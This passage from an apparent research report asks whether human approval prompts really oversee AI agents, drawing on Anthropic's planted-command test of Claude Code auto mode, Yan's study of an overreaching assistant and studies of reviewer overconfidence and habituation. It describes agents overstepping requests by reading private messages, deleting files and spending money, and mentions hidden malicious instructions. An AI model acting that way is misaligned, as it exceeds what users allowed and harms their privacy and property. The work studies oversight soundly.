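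More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had received one without finishing it. The lesson may have worked, or people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with. The format also leaves out everyone who doesn't click, which was about 90% of the staff in a typical month, although 56% clicked on at least one bad link over the eight months.

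The annual course seemed to do no better. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue because they had last completed it more than a year before. On average, 83.7% of the staff were up to date with the course, a rate that would reassure an auditor. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit that fades over the year than against a small permanent one.

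These results come from a single employer and measure clicks, not stolen passwords. But an earlier randomized study at another large organization found that employees who received such lessons did worse than those who received none. Ho and colleagues suggest that money may be better spent on hardware security keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. A password manager works even if the employee doesn't notice a wrong letter in the address. The training is still standard practice.

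### The rule that NIST withdrew

For years, many organizations also made people change their passwords every few months to lock out anyone who had stolen the old one. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested whether this worked, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. If they knew one password for an account, they could work out a later one within seconds about 41% of the time. People tended to make small, predictable changes, such as increasing a number at the end.

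The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidelines for American federal agencies, and many companies also follow them. In 2017, NIST advised against routine password changes, and its current guidelines, published in 2025, prohibit organizations from requiring them. Organizations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. NIST also tells organizations to reject new passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. A computer can do this check, so most users don't have to do anything extra.

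Security rules seldom disappear like this. Herley argued, as described earlier, that no observation can refute the claim that everyone without a given measure is insecure. But the case for password expiry included a narrower claim, that changing the password would lock out a thief who had the old one, and researchers could show that this was often false.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignored all this advice may have been making a sensible choice. Security advice protects users from the direct harm of attacks, but Herley thinks the effort of following it is usually a far greater burden. An attack harms a few people, while everyone has to follow the advice every day. According to Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, a profile of his work, the average internet user had about 25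 password-protected accounts but only 6.5 different passwords. Herley accepts that stronger passwords are harder to guess, but he doubts that this benefit always outweighs the effort.

An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the comparison can be. Suppose that each year one user in 100 falls for a fraud and spends 12 hours putting things right, and that the bank refunds any stolen money. Security experts advise everyone to inspect each web address before entering a password, which takes ten seconds a day. For a million users:

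| | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Time lost to fraud without the advice (10,000 victims × 12 hours) | 120,000 |
| Time spent following the advice (1,000,000 × 10 seconds × 365 days) | about 1,014,000 |

Even if the advice prevented every fraud, it would take more than eight times as many hours as it saved. To break even, it would have to take no more than 1.2 seconds a day, or 0.6 seconds if it prevented half of the frauds.

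The answer changes if victims lose more. If each also lost $10,000 that nobody refunded, the average loss per user would be $100 a year on top of the lost time. Following the advice takes about an hour a year, so if the advice works, it would be worth following for anyone who values an hour at less than $100.

Ignoring a security warning can also harm people other than the person who ignores it. Data breaches at American healthcare organizations exposed more than 133 million records in 2023. A nurse who ignores a warning may save a few seconds and expose thousands of patients' records, a choice that could be reasonable for her but bad for everyone else. Herley's argument is therefore better as an explanation of why people ignore advice than as a reason for employers to let them. It does mean that employers should estimate how many hours of staff time another course or prompt will take before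 adding it.

### What the effective measures share

The malware and phishing warnings are the clearest success among prompts that leave the decision to the user, probably mainly because they were nearly always right. Users lost little by obeying them and had little chance to learn from experience that they could safely ignore them. Certificate warnings and Android's permission list appeared mostly when nothing was wrong. Better wording can't fully make up for that, because people will still want to get past a false alarm even if they understand it perfectly.

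An effective warning also has to interrupt people. In a phishing experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 60 people checked their email thinking they were in a study about shopping. Internet Explorer had one warning that blocked the page and another that let users continue without responding. Of the people who saw the blocking warning, 45% were deceived, compared with 90% of those who saw the other. No one who saw Firefox's blocking warning was deceived. Interruption can't be sufficient by itself, because the two blocking warnings performed so differently. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 60 people were divided among several conditions.

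Several of the other gains came from shifting work from users to developers or software better placed to do it. Vista's prompts led software makers to remove needless demands for administrator rights. When a trustworthy site contained an advertisement from a malicious source, Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, while Chrome displayed a warning that people who trusted the site might well disbelieve. A password manager compares the web address the same way every time.

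Like these warnings, an agent's approval prompt can block an action until the user answers and state the specific danger in its main text. The warnings' accuracy is harder to copy. Google could keep one list of dangerous websites for everybody, but whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on what the user wants.

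## How many harmful actions do people stop when an agent asks?

In two experiments in August 2026, researchers planted unwanted actions among an agent's ordinary requests and counted how often people refused them. People stopped 13.6% of the planted actions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code and 59.6% in a smaller study by Yan. Because the unwanted actions were planted, these results come much closer to measuring protection than an approval rate does. The results differ mostly because the researchers gave people different tasks.

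### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) describes the larger experiment. Auto mode is Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic ran the experiment to find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

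A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

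Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
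| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check behind auto mode. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it let through. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous, or less dangerous than the experimenters thought.

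Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Habituation would explain it and fits the three-week experiment on permission warnings described earlier, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

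Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers who saw the command early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, approved it. The prompts in the study can't have worn out most of these people, although critics of approval prompts usually blame fatigue. The testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs.

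### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic had a stake in the result. It published the study to explain why new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode by default from August 14, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. A high human catch rate would have weakened its case for the change. The vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic still decided what to compare and publish. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported the figures without testing them, and no one appears to have replicated the study independently yet.

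The setting is a more serious problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer agents' permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. A tester who assumes that the study's machine is disposable may approve a command that would wipe it, which could be sensible, but might refuse the same command at home.

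Laboratory studies of browser warnings had this problem too. In one of them, people clicked through warnings less often when they were using their real passwords. Nobody has measured how much real stakes would change the way people answer an agent's prompts. But even if testers had refused three times as often on their own computers, they would still have approved 59% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic compared real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unintended harm more often with manual approval than with auto mode. These users had a real stake in the outcome, but they had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

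People may catch fewer harmful commands in practice than they did in the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The planted command was also "clearly dangerous", unlike many harmful commands. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" gives even an attentive reader little information about whether the command is harmful.

The testers' background isn't entirely clear. The article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), calls them "paid developers". An experienced developer should recognize a command that erases a disk, but someone who tests websites for a living might not. If many of the testers couldn't understand the commands, the study measured their knowledge as much as their attention.

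Willison responded the day after the article appeared. He agreed that people get tired of confirming things and that auto mode is a better solution, but he pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The claim he most wanted independently confirmed was that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He was skeptical of the announcement but did not really criticize the tester experiment.

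*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares ways to approve coding agents' commands, gives a stronger reason for caution. In one of its test sets, auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks. Catch rates of 89% on one set of commands and 3.9% on another show that the choice of commands matters a great deal, and Anthropic's article doesn't list the ones it used. The human figure presumably depends on that choice too. For example, someone who approves an obscure command might have refused one that named the folder it would delete.

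The study also gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so the 13.6% is hard to interpret. If testers also refused 13.6% of ordinary prompts, they did no better than the careless reviewer in the earlier example. If they refused hardly any, about one tester in seven noticed something wrong.

### Users approve commands but send back plans

Records of ordinary use give a rough idea of how often the testers would have refused harmless commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and refuse the other 3%. Nearly all the prompts are presumably for harmless commands. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, which would be evidence of some attention. After 50 prompts, however, they refused only 5% of the dangerous commands, barely above the 3% of all prompts that real users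 refuse. The comparison uses two different groups of people, so it is only a guess at what a proper control would have found.

The 97% figure replaced an earlier one of 93%, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March and its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) roughly repeated in May. The share of prompts that users refused therefore fell by more than half, but it isn't possible to tell why from approval rates alone. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have become better at proposing what they wanted, or the mix of users and commands may have changed, for instance if more people set allow rules.

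Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As evidence, it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That is 13 times the rate at which they reject single actions.

This contrast shows that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them, but it doesn't show that they check plans for danger. A user may send back a perfectly safe plan because she prefers a different design or forgot to mention a requirement. A plan also gives her much more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder. We would need to plant dangerous steps in some of the plans to find out whether people catch more of them there than in single commands.

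Developers' accounts suggest why the two rates differ so much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot misunderstandings and clumsy approaches in a plan, so it makes sense that they read plans closely.

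In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%). Reviewing code seems to be a separate habit from reviewing actions. A programmer who inspects every changed line may still approve a command that uploads a file without checking it, and the upload leaves no trace in the code.

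People who routinely looked at a line-by-line comparison of the changes were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. This may be because they are more careful in general. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison also gives them something concrete to check before approving.

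Unlike the participants in the tester experiment, these developers were describing work on their own projects. But they were reporting their habits from memory, and "often" may mean different things to different people. The sample also wasn't designed to be representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. The survey makes it more believable that inattention to agents' actions is common outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions get through as a result.

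### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

Yan's experiment measured both a catch rate and a false refusal rate, but for a very different kind of agent. The participants were American residents who didn't work in the software industry. Yan recruited them online on August 4 and 5, paid them $10 each, and had 113 left after applying exclusion criteria registered in advance. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and tidied up the travel plans.

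Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that the assistant did more than the user asked. No attacker was involved. The assistant was trying to help, for instance by looking through the user's bank transactions to plan a budget.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and wrongly refused 5.9% of the actions the task required, so they were about ten times as likely to refuse overreach as a required action. They approved about 73% of all prompts. Had they refused the same number at random, they would have stopped about 27% of the overreach, less than half of what they did stop.

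They also spent an average of nearly eight seconds on each prompt. Whatever else went wrong, they were reading the prompts and telling wanted actions from unwanted ones, so it is hard to call their review theater.

A model sorted the actions beforehand for a second group of 44. It let 8 required actions run and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group, of 35, wrote standing rules before the day began and answered prompts only when their rules called for them. The table shows the share of prompts that people refused for each overreach action.

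| Overreach action | Approved every action themselves | Model sorted the actions first | Wrote standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
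| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |

Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, which was free, might have been useful, and is hard to see as a harm. Without that call, the group asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the overreach. Yan scored each decision against the assigned task, so a participant who bought travel insurance because she liked the idea counts as having missed an overreach. The 59.6% therefore measures how often participants blocked actions nobody had requested, some of which people were glad to have. A participant could have scored well below 100% while always doing what she wanted.

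The score is too high for someone who refuses every action that costs money simply because they dislike spending it. But the required actions, which included a paid ride, had a high completion rate, which suggests that few people got their scores this way.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people who wrote standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who approved every action one by one. They set one rule for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information), choosing whether to allow it, be asked, or forbid it. Standing rules had looked promising because people could decide calmly what the assistant must never do, before it had suggested anything in particular.

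Of the 140 rules the participants wrote, 114 put off the decision by requiring the agent to ask, 16 prohibited the action and 10 allowed it. The participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Participants therefore explicitly approved nine-tenths of the overreach actions that went ahead under their own rules.

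Private information is the clearest case. The assistant didn't need to read bank records or private messages for any of the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have stopped both intrusions with no downside for the user. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule. Another 23 chose "ask", and 17 of them agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because the participants didn't know what would come up that day, and a rule against all spending would have left them without a ride to the airport. But everyone had answered questions about similar actions before the day began, and 17 of the 35 rule-writers later approved at least one thing that they had said an assistant should never do on its own initiative.

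It is harder to explain why the rule-writers approved a larger share of what they were asked about than the other groups did. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had already said "never", leaving the more permissive ones to answer the prompts, but this can't explain all of it because the 40% already counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may also have made people feel that they had dealt with the danger, and participants in all three groups did report feeling in control. The experiment can't test this, since the groups differed in several ways at once. The result doesn't show that rules are weak, because a "never" rule stops the action every time and these participants seldom wrote one.

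### The limits of a simulated day

Yan's paper is a single-author preprint. No participant lost money or had their messages read, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The 59.6% figure comes from 34 people, so another sample of the same size could easily give a figure several points higher or lower.

The first 100 submissions came from people randomly assigned to the three groups. Yan then added only rule-writers to bring that group closer in size to the others. These later recruits might have been less careful for some unrelated reason, so Yan repeated the analysis on the 94 usable participants from the first batch, only 16 of whom had written rules. The gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was 25 points in that batch, so the later recruits didn't cause it. The smaller gap between rule-writers and the group with the model's help is less certain, because it was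 not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

Yan had registered predictions that the rules would save people time and would match their earlier preferences better than the model did. The data supported neither, and reporting this counts in the paper's favor.

### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The two experiments differ in almost everything that might affect whether a person refuses.

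| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the assistant |
| What the prompt described | A command | An action in plain language |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Planted actions per person | 1 | 7 |
| Kind of action | Clearly dangerous | Unrequested, and sometimes welcome |
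| Planted actions refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary actions refused | Not reported | 5.9% |

The number of prompts can't account for much of the gap. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only about 17% of the time, far below 59.6%.

The share of bad actions may matter more. In Yan's simulation, 7 of the 18 prompts were for overreach, so a participant who had just refused a lounge pass had good reason to read the next prompt carefully. A tester in the coding study might answer dozens of harmless prompts without seeing a second dangerous one. The TSA's false bombs were meant to keep airport screeners alert when real threats were similarly rare. But when the model sorted the actions first, 7 of the 10 prompts were for overreach, and people blocked 53.9% of it, slightly less than the group that saw everything. Raising the share from one in dozens to 7 in 18 could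 still make a large difference, even if raising it further to 7 in 10 made none.

Wording probably helped too. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" is easier to understand than a shell command, where a reader who misreads one symbol may misjudge what the command will delete. Chrome's certificate warnings had also worked better when the main text named a serious problem.

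The two groups also needed different knowledge. People know whether they want an assistant to read their private messages, and they don't need training to refuse. Testers working on someone else's code had no such preference to go by, so they had to know what the command did, what was on the machine and whether anyone would miss it.

Yan's participants and the coding testers also understood their jobs differently. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", so answering prompts was their whole task. For the coding testers, a prompt interrupted the work the vendor was paying them to do. The testers' software experience should have helped them, but it may also have taught them that these prompts are nearly always harmless.

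Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the 46-point gap each one explains. The table of overreach actions is a reason not to treat either number as a general measure of human oversight. The same 34 people, on the same simulated day and with the same buttons, refused 12% of the airport calls and 79% of the public posts, a 67-point difference that is larger than the gap between the two studies.

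Someone using a coding agent at work resembles the testers in most respects, since the prompts show commands, interrupt other work and rarely involve anything harmful. Unlike the testers, she knows the project and has something to lose. Someone whose assistant shops and sends messages is closer to Yan's participants, at least in the first week. After a few thousand prompts about rides and calendar entries, she may resemble the testers more closely.

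A better experiment would show the same people the same actions both as raw commands and as plain descriptions. Some sessions would have a harmful action in every third prompt, and others would have one in every 200. The experiment would also record which harmless actions people refused. It would run on computers whose files they wanted to keep, with a hidden safeguard to prevent damage from a wrong click.

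## Do people who oversee agents know when they have stopped checking?

Security theater, in Schneier's sense, requires a gap between feeling secure and being secure. A user who knows she approves an agent's actions without reading them can keep backups, but one who believes she is still checking has little reason to. Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three permission systems, although those who wrote rules let through far more overreach by the agent than those who approved every action. This suggests a gap, but a single rating at the end of a simulated day doesn't show whether people can tell a good check from a poor one.

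The two most useful studies of this question are about reviewing finished code. Their participants could read what an agent had written, run it and try awkward cases. Someone answering an approval prompt usually sees a single command and can't try it first, so she is less likely to discover that she has misjudged it. But some harmful actions, such as deleting a mailbox, are easy to recognize without a test. Because of these differences, the catch rates for code don't carry over to prompts. The studies can still show whether people's confidence tracks their success, and whether they look less closely after a run of good work.

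### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant had to get it past automatic checks before handing it over. Two functions were correct. Two failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

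In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The faulty version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but the supplied checks did not include this case.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a recorded result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they fixed (4.30) than for those they missed (4.12).

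High confidence in an agent's code is often justified, because the code is often right. But people can't use their confidence to decide when to look again if they feel about as confident when the code is wrong. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

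Some of the misses had more to do with skill than with attention. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Previous experience with agents made no detectable difference.

A larger experiment also found that people's confidence didn't fall when their accuracy did. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. Programmers were more confident with poor explanations than with none, and judged less accurately with poor explanations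 than with good ones. An approval prompt that describes a command badly might have the same effect.

### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use their results to distinguish three things that people tend to call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured by asking them. Behavioral oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the planted defect.

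The distinction is useful because most of the participants who failed had not stopped checking. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| What the participant did | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
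| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, bringing the total to 28. The largest group of failures came early, in 23 attempts where people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

Taking any extra check as a sign of real oversight would have been wrong in 37 of those 65 attempts. One participant said that when the tests and the compulsory check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a set of interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports the same habit of treating test results as guarantees of correct code. Tests are good evidence about the requirements they cover, but it is a mistake to forget the ones they leave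 out.

### What people do notice

Participants were better at judging their effort than their success. They rated how thoroughly they had checked at an average of 4.14 out of 5 for the hidden defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Finding a defect is itself a reason to think you were thorough, so the ratings may partly reflect the outcome. Still, people seem to have had some idea when they had checked less than usual, without concluding that they had checked too little.

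Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who differed in how much they noticed that they had stopped checking its work. One knew that he was accepting work unread and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when she was really busy she might not realize she was doing it. A third had noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

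People who answer approval prompts give similarly mixed accounts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first, but the requests all began to look alike and "I stopped caring". So some users know they have stopped checking, but a survey can't measure how many others have stopped without noticing, and those people may be among the 48%.

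To learn whether people know when they have stopped checking, an experimenter would have to ask them how carefully they read each prompt and compare their answers with the problems they caught. Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' prompts but does not report how carefully the testers thought they had read them. The evidence that people misjudge their own checking is therefore much stronger for finished code than for prompts.

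### Time spent, and the effect of a recent failure

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time they spent fixing the defect. They also spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting while the agent rewrote the code. Their heart rates and eye movements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

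Other studies also suggest that time spent looking is some sign of attention. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied students using a tool that suggests code. Students who looked at suggestions for longer did better on attention checks, while those who accepted more suggestions did worse. But people can look longer without looking more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers spent up to 60% longer on complex code when it had that label, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not score how many faults the reviewers found.

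A visible failure may make people more vigilant for a short time. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success seems to have been enough to undo the vigilance, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Eleven cases from six people are too few to support much, since two or three weak programmers could have made a large difference. The success rate of 1 in 11 is also odd, because participants fixed about two in five hidden defects when no visible failure had come earlier in the same round. If a failure had only briefly raised their success rate, the rate should have returned to about two in five after a correct task. At that rate, 11 independent attempts would produce at most one success only about 3% of the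 time. Either an intervening success makes people more careless than they would otherwise have been, which seems a large effect for one short task, or these six people were unusual.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

A laboratory session is too short to show how months of reviewing mostly acceptable work affect a reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in public records from GitHub, where programmers share code. Coding agents there submit proposed changes, called pull requests, which people review before a project accepts them. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025, and it covered 11,429 reviews.

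Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the earliest tenth of the reviews, ordered by each person's experience, and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same range, their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5-point figure overstates how much a typical reviewer changed, because it pools everyone's reviews, so the busiest reviewers count for more. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the average reviewer's approval rate rose by about six points. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. Even at the end, most reviews did not approve the change, whereas Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.

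### Did the agents simply get better?

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, which other researchers had found with browser and phone warnings. But all the main agents received updates in 2025, and reviewers may have approved more changes because more of them were sound. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound change and rejects 90% of the unsound ones. If 80% of changes are unsound, she approves 28% of them. If the agents improve and only 20% are unsound, she would approve 82% while checking just as carefully.

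| What changes | New approval rate | Unsound changes approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 8 |
| The share of unsound changes falls from 80% to 64% | 42.4% | 6.4 |
| The reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 72% | 42.4% | 22.4 |

The same rise in approvals could mean that slightly less bad code got through or nearly three times as much.

The researchers tried several ways to separate the two. The best evidence for their view is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen over time for newcomers and veterans alike. But each person's experience also grows over time, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, there isn't much data to separate the two effects. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code as their experience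 grew.

Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient about everything. The agents may still have improved, since that would raise approval only for their own code. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, which rules out shorter pull requests as the explanation, but code can improve without getting shorter.

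The researchers rely heavily on the comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have gone on inspecting it as closely. But a comment usually records a problem or question that a reviewer thought worth raising, and better code gives a careful reader fewer of these. If the code had improved, comments would have fallen as approvals rose even if reviewers were reading just as closely. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this reflects time spent waiting in a queue more than time spent reading.

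A reviewer who has learned which agent makes careless mistakes could also reasonably spend less time checking the others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an analysis of 26,283 accepted pull requests, found that on several measures code quality differed more between agents than between agents and people.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Habituation is plausible, but without such a measure it is hard to distinguish from reviewers responding sensibly to better work. Planting similar faults early and late in the same reviewers' histories would be a fairer test.

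Broader records of code review are mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that went unreviewed fell from more than half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reviewers at AI developers' open projects are writing fewer comments per line of code. All of these figures measure review activity, which guarantees little, as the 65 attempts with an extra check show.

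### Signs of a real review

The surest sign that someone is really reviewing is that they catch faults a tester has planted and approve sound work. Without a planted fault, the next best sign is that they looked at something that could have changed their mind. In the billing task, that meant trying a refund. For an approval prompt, it might mean opening the script that "python3 setup.py" would run, or checking which folder a delete command points to. Asking the agent whether the command is safe is weaker evidence, because the agent may repeat the mistake that produced the command.

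A reviewer who can say what might go wrong is more convincing than one who says she is confident. Response time can help rule out a review, since nobody reads a long script in half a second, but a slow response doesn't prove that one took place, because the user may have been doing something else.

An ordinary click log contains little evidence of whether a user checked a command before answering the prompt. It records the command, the answer and perhaps the time. If one user reads the script before clicking "allow" and another clicks after spending a minute on her email, the log will contain the same entry for both.

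## Who gains from a recorded approval?

An approval log may be useful to several parties when something goes wrong, even if it can't show whether the user read the command. The user's bank may need to know whether she authorized a payment, and her employer may need to know who gave an agent access to customer files. The company that sold the agent may want to show that the decision was hers. She may want the log herself if it shows that the agent acted without asking.

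### Permission and blame

An approval does what it appears to do when the decision belongs to the user because nobody else knows the right answer. If an assistant offers to add $12 of travel insurance and the user agrees, the $12 is hers to spend, and she has no grounds for complaint if she later regrets it. The same is true when she decides who may read her messages or which of her photographs to delete.

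It is different if she approves "python3 setup.py" and the script steals her passwords. She agreed to install a package, and nothing in the prompt suggested the script would do anything else. Similarly, someone who asks a plumber to replace a tap hasn't agreed to a flooded kitchen if he forgets to turn off the water.

The hardest cases are those where the user could have seen the harm but didn't look. Suppose the prompt names the folder that holds a writer's only copy of a manuscript and says that the deletion is permanent, and she clicks "allow" out of habit. Most people would say that she is partly to blame. But the company may have been able to foresee the click. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A company that knows of such a result can expect most users to approve a dangerous command, so it can't put all the blame on the one who is harmed.

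### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system she only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

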